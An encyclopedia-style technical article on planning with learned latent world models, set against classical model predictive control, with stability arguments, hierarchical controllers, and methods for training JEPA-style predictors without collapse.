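# Hierarchical planning with learned world models and model predictive control

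## Planning by imagining the results of actions

Hierarchical planning with learned world models is a method of choosing actions in robotics and machine learning. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Before acting, a planner uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences. It scores these results, carries out the start of the best sequence, observes what happened and plans again. Control engineers call this approach model predictive control (MPC) and have long used it with equations they wrote themselves. The hierarchical form has two or more planners at different time scales. The slow planner picks intermediate states, or subgoals, and the fast one finds actions to reach them.

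### The planning loop

The state of an environment is whatever determines what can happen next. For a ball rolling on a floor, the state is its position and velocity. The agent, meaning the robot or program that acts, rarely has access to the state. Instead, it receives an observation, usually a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a small displacement or a motor command.

Raw images are awkward to predict because most of their pixels are irrelevant to the task, so many recent world models work on a compressed form. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. LeWorldModel is a small example. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt it from the published code and paper. The model's encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers.

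At each decision the planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then draws up candidates, each of them one sequence of actions. For every candidate it runs the predictor on the current latent state and the first action, feeds the result back in together with the second action, and continues to the end of the sequence. To imagine a future means no more than this. The chain of predictions is a rollout, and the horizon is how far ahead it reaches, in model steps or in time. Each rollout then gets a cost, a number that is lower for better outcomes. With *E* for the encoder, *P* for the predictor, *H* for the horizon, *C* for the cost, and $o_0$ and $o_g$ for the current image and the goal image, the whole calculation fits on a line:

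$$\hat z_0 = E(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \text{choose } a_0,\dots,a_{H-1} \text{ to minimise } C(\hat z_H, E(o_g)).$$

A common choice for *C* is the latent goal distance, the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal image. Some planners instead add up the distances at every imagined step. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions of the best candidate and takes a new image. The planner then starts over from that image, so errors in the old rollout do not carry over into the new one.

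Planning this way takes many predictions even for toy tasks. The planner in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) samples 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds, keeps the best 30, and samples the next round's candidates near those. Each candidate is five model steps long, and each step covers a block of five basic actions. One plan therefore takes 9,000 rollouts, or 45,000 predictions, to look 25 basic actions ahead.

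### A ball, a wall and a door

Suppose a wall with one door divides a room in two. A ball rests against the wall, and its goal is on the other side, 10 units away straight through the wall. The door is 30 units along the wall, and the ball moves 2 units per action. The route through the door is 30 units along the wall and then about 31.6 units diagonally to the goal, which takes 31 actions. The straight-line distance to the goal rises from 10 units to 31.6 during the first 15 actions and does not fall below 10 again until the 26th.

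Even with a perfect predictor and an exhaustive search, how far ahead the planner must look depends on how its cost measures distance to the goal. If the cost is straight-line distance and the horizon is 25 actions, the best plan is to stay put, because heading for the door would leave the ball 11.6 units from the goal, farther than if it stayed where it was. Replanning gives the same result, so the ball never leaves the wall. With a horizon of 26 actions, the ball goes through the door. If the cost is instead the length of the shortest open route, a horizon of one action is enough, because the first step towards the door lowers the cost from 61.6 to 59.6.

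In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) ran a version of this test with a latent goal distance from a pretrained image encoder. The ball reached the goal in 21 of 25 trials when both were in the same room and in 6 of 25 when they were in different rooms. To examine the cost separately from prediction error, they drew the ball at every permitted position and compared the latent state of each drawing with the goal image's. The distance was often a useful guide near the goal, but farther away it could be low for positions on the wrong side of the wall, which look similar. They then used recorded trajectories to fit a correction to the cost, leaving the encoder, predictor and search settings unchanged, and success when the ball and goal were in different rooms rose to 24 of 25.

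*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a measurement consistent with this. In a similar two-room environment, among pairs of states with the same true separation, squared latent distance was about 4% smaller for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room.

The wall's effect varies between models. Singh preregistered a test of the same-room advantage, with goals at matched distances, and found a gap of 39.1 percentage points on one trained model. The gap shrank to 12.7 points when the actions were scaled differently, and it was -6.4 points on another trained model. A gap measured on a single model is therefore weak evidence about the method. The distance of the goal also made a large difference in Singh's tests. With the released LeWorldModel weights, the planner reached 84% of goals 25 frames ahead in a recording and 14% of goals 100 frames ahead, although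 it had three times as many steps for the far ones.

### Planning compared with a trained policy

The main alternative to planning is a policy, a learned function that outputs an action directly, without searching. It is trained on examples of good behaviour or by trial and error with a reward. A policy trained to reach one goal must be retrained to reach another. A goal-conditioned policy reduces the need for retraining by also taking the goal as input, but it can still fail on goals or surroundings unlike those in its training data.

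A planner needs only a new goal image or a new cost to take on a new task. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the agent's task from reaching a state to avoiding it by flipping the sign of the cost, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged.

Whether planning outperforms a trained policy depends on the data. Sobal and colleagues compared a planner with five kinds of trained policy on navigation recordings without reward labels. With plentiful good recordings from a two-room environment, the planner had the lowest success rate, at 79.6% compared with 86% to 100% for the policies. When no recording passed through the door between the rooms, the planner fell to 34.4% and four of the policies fell to between 8% and 26%. The fifth policy, whose training arranges latent states by the number of steps between them, still reached every goal. In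 mazes with layouts absent from the training data, only the planner solved the task.

Search also takes more computation than a single call to a policy. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) weighs this against a better chance of handling situations outside the training data. Planning also works poorly when the cost function is a bad one. In the two-room comparison in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a goal-conditioned policy succeeded in about 85% of trials, while a planner that used plain latent distance to the goal as its cost succeeded in 7%. The same planner reached about 97% when its cost was an estimate of the time between states. Having to change only the cost function is therefore an advantage when someone can supply one that suits the new goal, which is often difficult.

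### Origins

The idea of choosing actions by predicting their results is much older than machine learning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to optimal control in the 1950s. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent learn from neural networks' predictions of future observations. *Learning a world model and planning with a self-organizing, dynamic neural system* (2003) describes a network that learns how actions change perceptions and uses this knowledge to plan its behaviour.

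The current line of work starts with "World Models", a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber. Their system compressed images with one network, predicted the compressed images with a second, and used both to support a small controller trained to maximize reward. The controller was a policy, so the system did not search over plans. PlaNet, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to predict latent states and rewards, and at every decision it searched for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Its successor, Dreamer, returned to using a policy, which it trained on imagined rollouts. All three systems depended on a reward for one task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos contrast them with later systems such as DINO-WM, which take a goal image instead and so can switch goals without learning a new reward predictor.

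### LeCun's 2022 architecture

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that proposes a way to combine ideas without claiming to have originated them. The design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state, as the encoder does in the loop above. The world model predicts future states, and a cost module turns them into a single number. The actor proposes action sequences and improves them. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task.

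LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the cost and adjust the plan accordingly. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say this approach differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the cost is a known function inside the agent, so the agent can calculate the cost of an action without first taking it.

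LeCun's proposed agent can act in two ways. In "Mode-1", the actor's policy chooses an action directly from the estimated state, without using the world model. "Mode-2" is the planning loop. LeCun compares the two modes to the fast and slow thinking that psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. Mode-2 requires a lot of computation, and because the agent has a single world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. To address this, LeCun suggests having the planner solve a task and training a policy to reproduce its actions. The policy can then act alone or provide an initial guess for the planner's search.

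The paper's most important proposal for hierarchy is to stack predictors. Each is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder and predictor that learn to predict latent states rather than pixels. A lower JEPA keeps a lot of detail and predicts a short way ahead. An upper one takes the lower one's latent states as input, drops what it cannot predict, and predicts further ahead. In LeCun's example, a driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the movements of the wheel and pedals. Beyond that, the path depends on traffic and lights, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive.

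Planning then runs from the top down. The upper level searches for a short sequence of abstract actions that leads to a low final cost. Each abstract action sets a condition, and the lower level searches for real actions that meet it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes, where one condition might be that the ingredients are properly mixed. For the ball, the upper level would set the doorway as a subgoal. This removes the trap in the worked example, because every step along the wall now brings the ball closer to its target, and 15 actions are enough to reach it.

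LeCun calls hierarchical planning "a difficult topic with few solutions" and concedes that the scheme is greedy, because the upper level settles its plan before the lower level searches for a way to carry it out. He suggests optimising both levels together. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI, a company to build world models, which reportedly raised $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, describes a working version of the stacked design, trained on simulated and real robot data.

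### Why long plans are hard

Keeping one planner and lengthening its horizon would be a simpler way to deal with the wall, but it has two problems, both of which Zhang and colleagues give as reasons for using a hierarchy.

Errors add up over a rollout. After the first step, the predictor works from its own output, so a small mistake in the ball's position at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4. Accurate one-step predictions do not guarantee good plans. Singh compared three trained models whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate models planned better for near goals but not for far ones, where the two most accurate models left the agent farther from the goal than random actions did.

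The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon. If the ball can move in 8 directions, there are $8^H$ sequences of *H* actions: 32,768 for 5 actions, and about $4 \times 10^{22}$ for 25. The planner described earlier tries only 9,000. It can still succeed because similar sequences tend to have similar results, so a search can improve on its better guesses without checking every sequence. Grouping five actions into one model step reduces the number of predictions, but the planner must still choose 50 numbers for 25 actions, with two numbers per action. An upper level that could treat "to the door" and "to the goal" as single steps would have only two choices to make, provided its predictor is right about where such long steps end.

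## Classical model predictive control and what learning changes

Charles Cutler, a chemical engineer, outlined model predictive control in a 1969 PhD proposal and turned it into dynamic matrix control, which most large refineries still use. In France, Jacques Richalet had a similar software package, IDCOM, by 1973, and the two men probably did not know of each other's work before 1979. The method suited refineries because their temperatures and pressures change slowly enough for a computer to work out a plan between measurements, and because they often earn most when they run close to a limit. Rawlings's *MPC* reproduces a 2003 count of 4,542 industrial applications, of which 1,985 were in refining and 13 in aerospace and defence.

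According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, engineers had working controllers almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints. That proof matters for learned models because it gives requirements for a planner's model, cost function and search.

### The finite-horizon problem

Control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, which they call the input. At every decision the controller measures the current state $x_0$ and solves

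$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\ell(x_k,u_k) + T(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in X,\quad u_k\in U,\quad x_H\in X_T.$$

The function $f$ is the model and $H$ is the horizon. The stage cost $\ell$ applies to every step. It is usually quadratic, such as $x^2+u^2$, so it grows with the distance from the goal (here at zero) and with the control effort. The terminal cost $T$ applies only to the last state. $X$ and $U$ are the sets of permitted states and inputs. For example, a reactor may have a maximum temperature, and a valve has a maximum opening. The terminal constraint requires the plan to end in the set of states $X_T$. The controller applies $u_0$ and solves the problem again from the next measured state.

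Engineers replan because models are inexact and can't predict every disturbance. They use a finite horizon because an infinite sum is usually too hard to minimise directly when states and inputs are constrained.

### Why a short horizon can be dangerous

In a system with a single-number state $x$, input $u$ and next state $x' = 2x+u$, the state doubles at every step if the input is 0. Suppose the planner has a one-step horizon, a stage cost of $x^2+u^2$ and no terminal cost. It cannot change the current $x$, so it minimises this cost by choosing $u=0$. It makes the same choice at every step, and the state keeps doubling even though each input is optimal for the planner's cost.

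Now add a terminal cost $p\,x'^2$. The planner minimises $u^2+p(2x+u)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u=-\frac{2p}{1+p}\,x,\qquad x'=\frac{2}{1+p}\,x.$$

The state shrinks whenever $p$ is above 1. The natural choice is the $p$ for which $p\,x^2$ equals the cost of acting optimally forever from $x$. That cost is $x^2$ now plus the minimum cost of everything that follows, so $p = 1+4p/(1+p)$, which gives $p=2+\sqrt5\approx4.24$. The input is then about $-1.62x$ and the next state about $0.38x$. With this terminal cost, planning one step ahead gives the same input as planning over an infinite horizon. This controller multiplies the state by a constant and is called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR).

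The other fix is a longer horizon. With no terminal cost, a two-step planner only holds the state at its current size. A three-step planner halves the state at each step, and a five-step planner shrinks it to about 0.385 of its size, nearly the infinite-horizon result. The horizon needed depends on the system. In one textbook example, a system with two state variables is stable without control, but a five-step planner makes it unstable, with a deviation that grows by about 31% per step. A planner needs at least seven steps to keep this system stable. Rudolf Kalman warned in 1960 that engineers wrongly assumed optimal controllers were stable.

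The doubling system also shows why replanning helps. After a disturbance of 0.01, the error grows to 10.24 in ten steps if the controller keeps to its old inputs, but falls below a millionth if the controller recalculates the input at every step.

Limits on the input can make some states unrecoverable. Suppose $u$ must lie between -1 and 1. From any state above 1, even the strongest input leaves the next state larger, so no controller can bring the system back. A terminal constraint keeps the planner away from this region. The LQR input stays within the limits for states up to 0.618, so the engineer can require every plan to end in that range. A one-step planner can meet that requirement from states up to 0.809, and a two-step planner from states up to 0.905. As the horizon grows, this bound approaches 1 without reaching it. A longer horizon enlarges the region where the controller works,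 while the terminal cost and constraint account for what happens after the plan ends.

### The stability argument

The general proof compares each plan with the one before it. Let the best plan from state $x$ be $u_0^*,\dots,u_{H-1}^*$, passing through the states $x_1^*,\dots,x_H^*$ at a total cost of $V(x)$. The controller applies $u_0^*$ and, if the model is exact, the system arrives at $x_1^*$. Dropping $u_0^*$ from the old plan and appending a safe input $s$ that keeps the state inside $X_T$ gives a plan that respects every limit, so the planning problem at $x_1^*$ has at least one solution. A controller that finds a plan once will therefore always find one, a property called recursive feasibility.

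The shifted plan costs

$$V(x)-\ell(x,u_0^*)+\big[\,\ell(x_H^*,s)+T(f(x_H^*,s))-T(x_H^*)\,\big].$$

The subtracted term is the step already taken, and the bracket is the change at the far end of the plan. If the safe input lowers $T$ by at least its own stage cost, the bracket is zero or negative. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted one, and so

$$V(x_1^*)\le V(x)-\ell(x,u_0^*).$$

The optimal cost falls at each step by at least the stage cost just incurred. Since the optimal cost cannot drop below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state must approach the goal. A function that falls in this way is a Lyapunov function. The *C21 MPC Lecture Notes* also base stability on recursive feasibility and a falling cost.

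The argument needs the following:

- The model is exact, and the controller knows the full state.
- The stage cost is zero at the goal and grows with distance from it.
- From every state in $X_T$, some permitted input keeps the state in $X_T$ and lowers $T$ by at least the stage cost.
- The optimal cost is small for states near the goal.
- The first planning problem has a solution.
- The solver finds the best plan, or at least one that costs no more than the shifted plan.

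These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the one-step example, the condition on $T$ holds only when $p$ is at least $2+\sqrt5$, yet every $p$ above 1 gives a stable controller. The condition still explains why the ball is trapped behind the wall. No action there lowers the straight-line distance, so that distance is a poor terminal cost.

Robust MPC plans with a margin for error instead of assuming an exact model. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.01 hits the doubling system at every step and the LQR corrects deviations from the plan. At each step, the deviation shrinks to 0.38 of its size and then grows by at most 0.01, so it never exceeds about 0.016. The corrections use up to 0.026 of input, so the planned inputs must stay within 0.974 instead of 1. Engineers call the band around the planned path a tube, and they call reducing the limits constraint tightening. Both require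 someone to supply a bound on the disturbance.

### Slow and fast layers

Industrial plants have long used layered controllers. Usually a slow upper layer plans with a simplified model of the whole plant and sends reference values to faster controllers, which deal with disturbances. Riccardo Scattolini reviewed distributed and hierarchical MPC in 2009. In *A switched MPC approach to hierarchical control*, Scattolini, Colaneri and De Vito have the slow layer decide which actuators to use in the next interval and what each must deliver. A faster MPC layer then drives those actuators.

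The upper layer may produce a plan that the lower layer cannot carry out, and LeCun's greedy scheme has the same weakness. Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems*, prevent this with "contracts". Their simulated quadcopter has a planner with 0.5-second steps and a tracking controller with 0.05-second steps. The contract is a precomputed bound on how far the vehicle can stray from its reference path under the tracking controller. The planner enlarges every obstacle by that bound and tightens the other limits to match. It also checks the path at the 0.05-second steps between its own, so that the path cannot cut through the corner of an obstacle.

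Every plan must end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as a standstill. With this terminal constraint, Kögel and colleagues use the shifted-plan argument to prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, both layers' problems will always have one. The planner can also choose between two contracts. One allows speeds up to 1.5 metres per second with a wide bound, and the other allows up to 1.0 metre per second with a narrower bound, which lets the vehicle pass closer to obstacles.

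With a single contract and a horizon of 15 slow steps, or 7.5 seconds, the planner found no way round the obstacle. With 30 steps it found one, but the calculation took up to 60 seconds when only half a second was available. The shorter horizon took 0.4 seconds. The quadcopter did not collide in any of the single-contract runs, even when the planner found no way round. With two contracts, it reached the goal by a direct route. A vehicle can keep to its contract and never reach the goal, because the proof covers only collisions and limits.

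### Known equations and learned predictors

The table sets typical versions of the two approaches side by side.

| | Classical MPC | Planning with a latent world model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Physical quantities, measured or estimated | Latent state that an encoder computes from images |
| Model | Equations from physics or from tests on the plant | Predictor trained on recordings |
| Cost | Quadratic, with weights set by hand | Latent goal distance, or a learned reward or value |
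| Search | Convex solver for linear models, nonlinear solver otherwise | Usually sampling, sometimes gradients |
| Limits on states | Hard constraints | Usually none |
| After the horizon | Terminal cost and constraint | Often nothing, sometimes a learned value |
| Guarantees | Feasibility and stability, if the assumptions hold | None in general |

In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a solver can find the best plan reliably and quickly. The tracking controller of Kögel and colleagues solves a convex problem at every fast step. Their planner's problem is not convex because it includes the choice of passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Classical MPC with nonlinear equations is also nonconvex, and its solver may return a plan that is only locally optimal.

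A latent planner can easily restore one assumption of the stability argument. If it includes the shifted old plan among its candidates, it will never choose a plan with a higher predicted cost than the shifted plan. The other assumptions are harder to restore. The predictor is not exact, and the latent state may omit something important. The terminal cost is the latent goal distance, which is not designed to decrease under a safe input. However, a latent planner can work from camera images of objects such as rope, whose physical state is hard to describe compactly.

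### Attempts to recover guarantees

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls combining learned dynamics with formal guarantees a critical frontier. Several recent papers on learning and MPC instead start from known equations and train a network to imitate the MPC controller, which saves the time needed to solve each optimization problem. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that a small imitation error does not by itself guarantee that the system is stable or stays within its limits.

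Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, fix the largest tolerable imitation error in advance, tighten the constraints to allow for it, and alternate between training and checking the network until it meets the bound in a probabilistic sense. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also treats the imitation error as a disturbance. In its stability condition, the tolerable error is inversely proportional to a growth factor of the dynamics raised to the power of the horizon minus one. If the factor is 2, the tolerable error for a ten-step horizon is 1/512 of that for a one-step horizon.

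The theory of model predictive control with predictions from data is most developed for linear systems. *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control* (Berberich and Allgöwer, 2024) reviews methods that predict directly from recordings, without a model. If the recorded inputs of a linear system vary enough, every possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of recorded segments of that length, so the planner can search over the weights. The guarantees in the review extend to noisy data and some nonlinear systems.

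Latent models add the risk that the encoder discards information needed for control. For example, the doubling system could have a second state variable that decays to zero without control, so that $x'=2x+u$ and $y'=0.5y+u$. An encoder that keeps only $y$ allows perfect prediction, because the next $y$ depends only on $y$ and $u$. But a controller that uses only $y$ can bring it to zero while $x$ grows without limit. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard JEPA training recipe permits this. The recipe combines a next-step prediction loss with a term that keeps the latent states spread out, and both can reach their minimum even if the encoder drops every unstable direction.

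To fix this, they replace or supplement the spreading term with a network that reconstructs the actions in a stretch of recording from its first and last latent states. They prove that, for linear systems with varied enough actions, perfect reconstruction requires the encoder to keep every direction the actions can reach within that stretch.

They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. An LQR controller built from the latent model failed in all ten trials with the standard recipe and succeeded in all ten with the remedy. Planners that searched and replanned succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either kind of model, so the standard models had kept enough information for them. But on a simulated two-legged walker, replanning did not make up for the lost information. The walker moved forward an average of 0.06 and 0.66 metres with the two standard models, 9.15 metres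 with the remedy and 14.43 metres with the true simulator.

A property proved for the latent state must also hold for the physical system. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) cites earlier work by its authors that gives conditions under which a latent Lyapunov function implies that the physical system is stable. It also notes that a well-known method for filtering out unsafe actions in latent space left this question open.

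Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use the tubes of robust MPC in latent space. They obtain the disturbance bound by conformal prediction, measuring the predictor's errors on transitions held out from training and choosing a bound that all but a small share of those errors satisfy. A 5% chance of failure over a 20-step plan allows 0.25% per step, and a finite bound at that level requires at least 399 held-out transitions. The planner uses the bound to compute a tube and the feedback that corrects deviations. It keeps the tube close to the held-out data and away from states that a learned classifier marks as forbidden. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan.

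In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The method respected the limit in 94% of runs. The same planner without tubes did so in 31%, and a planner with no constraints never did. In a second task, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle. The method avoided the obstacle in every run and reached the goal in 89%. The unconstrained planner always reached the goal but hit the obstacle in 46% of runs.

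The theorem assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the held-out errors (roughly, that both come from the same distribution). But a planner chooses its own actions and may steer the robot to states where the predictor is worse. Nath and colleagues collect the held-out data from runs with varied starts and goals, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. The theorem also relies on a linear approximation of the predictor around the plan, and it does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. With 35 runs per task, even zero safety failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 8%.

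## Training a model to predict in latent space

A latent world model learns from recordings of an agent's camera images, the actions it took between them and sometimes its joint readings. The recordings don't need rewards or descriptions of the task. Failed attempts also help, because they show what an action leads to.

### One-step and rollout losses

The basic training example is a recorded image $o_t$, the action $a_t$ that followed it and the next image $o_{t+1}$. The predictor estimates the latent state of the second image from that of the first and the action. The one-step loss is the squared error, averaged over the recordings:

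$$\mathcal L_1=\lVert P(E(o_t),a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

In teacher forcing, the predictor's input is always a true latent state, never its own prediction. This teaches the predictor what each action does in situations like those in the recordings. If the same state and action can have several outcomes, the loss is lowest when the predictor outputs their average. For a ball that rolls left off a ridge half the time and right the other half, the best prediction lies between the latent states for the two outcomes and may not match any real image.

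One image does not show how fast anything is moving, so most predictors also receive a few earlier latent states and actions. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on up to 14 frames. Results improved a lot between one frame and two, which is enough to infer velocity. Three frames worked best in simulators, and five worked best on DROID, a large collection of videos of people operating robot arms by remote control.

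Many models use the blocks of five actions mentioned earlier, keeping every fifth image and joining the five actions in between into one longer action. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped object into place, each action has two numbers, so a block has ten. Zhang and colleagues use such blocks in all their simulated tasks. These models don't predict the states between the images they keep, and a horizon given in steps is ambiguous unless the paper also gives the block length.

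During planning the predictor works from its own output, and the rollout loss trains it for that. Starting from $\hat z_t=E(o_t)$, the predictor runs through $k$ recorded actions, with $\hat z_{i+1}=P(\hat z_i,a_i)$, and the loss compares the result with the real image at that time:

$$\mathcal L_k=\lVert \hat z_{t+k}-E(o_{t+k})\rVert^2.$$

The two losses differ because the latent states of real images fill only a small part of latent space. For a ball on an empty floor, only its two coordinates vary between images, so the latent states form a two-dimensional surface in a space of, say, 192 dimensions. A prediction usually lands slightly off that surface. The one-step loss never trains the predictor on inputs off the surface, so its outputs for them could be anything. The rollout loss trains it on such inputs, with the correct targets.

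Terver and colleagues trained models on the sum of the losses from $\mathcal L_1$ up to $\mathcal L_k$. Adding the two-step loss improved planning, but adding losses for more steps made it worse in simulators. The best $k$ was six on DROID, which contains real video. They argue that longer training rollouts make the predictor less accurate on true latent states but also less prone to amplify its own errors, and that the second effect is larger on real video.

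### Collapse and three remedies

When the encoder and predictor train together, the encoder also produces the prediction targets. If the encoder maps every image to the same latent state and the predictor always outputs that state, both losses are zero. This failure is called collapse, and it makes the latent goal distance zero for every candidate, so the planner cannot rank them. Training pushes toward collapse from the start, because halving all latent states and the predictor's outputs cuts the squared loss to a quarter without improving any prediction.

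PlaNet and Dreamer avoided collapse by training their latent states to reconstruct the image, which a constant latent state cannot do. Models that predict only latent states need another way to prevent collapse.

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen. DINO-WM trains only a predictor on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), does the same with a video encoder. Because the encoder is frozen, the prediction targets are fixed and can't collapse. However, these encoders output a list of numbers for every image patch, and the predictor has to predict all of them at every step of every rollout. V-JEPA 2-AC has 256 patches with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers per frame, compared with 192 for LeWorldModel.

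PLDM, the planner that Sobal and colleagues tested on navigation, trains its own encoder and adds two terms to the loss. The variance term penalises any coordinate of the latent state that varies too little across a batch of images. The covariance term penalises correlations between coordinates, which could otherwise all carry the same information. PLDM's full loss also rewards smooth change over time and includes a term for recovering actions, according to *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists the variance and covariance terms alongside another common safeguard, computing the targets with a slowly moving average of the encoder.

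*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains with only the prediction loss and one penalty, SIGReg, so there is only one weight to tune. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. It draws random directions, 1,024 of them in Zhang and colleagues' version, and projects a batch of latent states onto each. A statistical test then measures how far the projections onto each direction are from a standard normal distribution. If all possible projections are standard normal, the whole distribution must be too. This is stricter than a variance term, because a coordinate that is -1 half the time and 1 the other half has a variance of 1 but is far from normal.

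The resulting model has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times as fast as models built on large pretrained encoders. Liu and colleagues reproduce the success rates from the LeWorldModel paper, for goals 25 actions ahead:

| | Two rooms | Reaching with a jointed arm | Push-T | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |

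No remedy is best on every task, and LeWorldModel does worst on two-room navigation, the visually simplest of the four. The benchmark has only 50 problems per task, so a single problem changes the success rate by two percentage points, and small gaps mean little. Results for the same method also differ between papers. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T is 66% in Terver and colleagues' tests and 84% in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). In the latter paper, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 84% to 17% when the goals were moved from 25 to 75 actions away. On unfamiliar mazes, PLDM's fell from 100% on the shortest routes to 44% on the longest.

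### Latent states that leave out the robot

An encoder can satisfy all these penalties and still discard what the planner needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) call such an encoder lazy. They trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One bounces by itself, and the other moves only when the agent pushes it and has to reach a target without a collision. The latent states were well spread out, but the distance between two states correlated at 0.40 with the difference in the bouncing ball's position and at -0.001 with the difference in the controlled ball's position. The encoder may still have recorded the controlled ball in some form, but minimising latent distance to a goal image gave the planner no signal for moving it.

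Zhang and colleagues found a more severe case on DROID, where the room, lighting, camera position and objects change from one recording to the next. Their model's latent representation retained information about the scene but not the arm. The scene is easy to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording, while the arm's next position depends on the action and on contacts that are hard to foresee.

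They prove that penalties like SIGReg cannot rule this out. Suppose the encoder assigns each scene one random draw from a normal distribution and returns that latent state for every frame of the episode. The latent states are then normally distributed across episodes, which satisfies the penalty. But the latent state never changes within an episode, so a predictor that copies its input and ignores the action is always right. Variance and covariance terms fail for the same reason, because they too are computed from the pooled latent states without regard to how one follows another. The argument applies only when scenes vary. If every recording has the same background, the encoder cannot use differences between scenes to spread out the latent states.

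The variance of the latent states divides into a part between episodes, which reflects the scene, and a part within episodes, which reflects movement. On DROID, 75% of the variance was between episodes. In a simulated task where an arm moves a cube in a fixed scene, the share was 28%. In the collapsed DROID models, the share was over 98%, and substituting actions from another episode changed the predicted rollout by less than 5%.

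DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues compared each planned path of the gripper with the human operator's path in 16 clips. The score is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a plan that leaves the arm still. Without a further loss, planning failed: scores never rose above single digits during training and then dropped below zero. The remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss, in which a small network $I$ must recover the action from two successive latent states:

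$$\mathcal L_{\text{idm}}=\lVert I(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2.$$

If the latent state never changes within an episode, the best $I$ can do is output an average action, so the loss stays high however long training lasts. A single-level model trained with this loss scored about 31%. The score shows that the plans improved, but it is not a success rate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the simulated cube, no episode with a very low score succeeded, and most with a higher score still failed.

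Toso and colleagues' remedy for lost unstable directions, described above, also recovers actions from latent states. Such a loss seems able to replace the other penalties on some datasets but not others. On DROID, Zhang and colleagues found that without SIGReg, the latent states shrank to between 1 and 14 effective dimensions out of 384, whatever the weight of the inverse-dynamics loss. The resulting plans were worse than not moving. A DROID action has only seven numbers, which a few dimensions can encode. Liu and colleagues, however, used inverse dynamics as the only safeguard in the table's four simulated tasks and still reached 94%, 63%, 83% and 85%.

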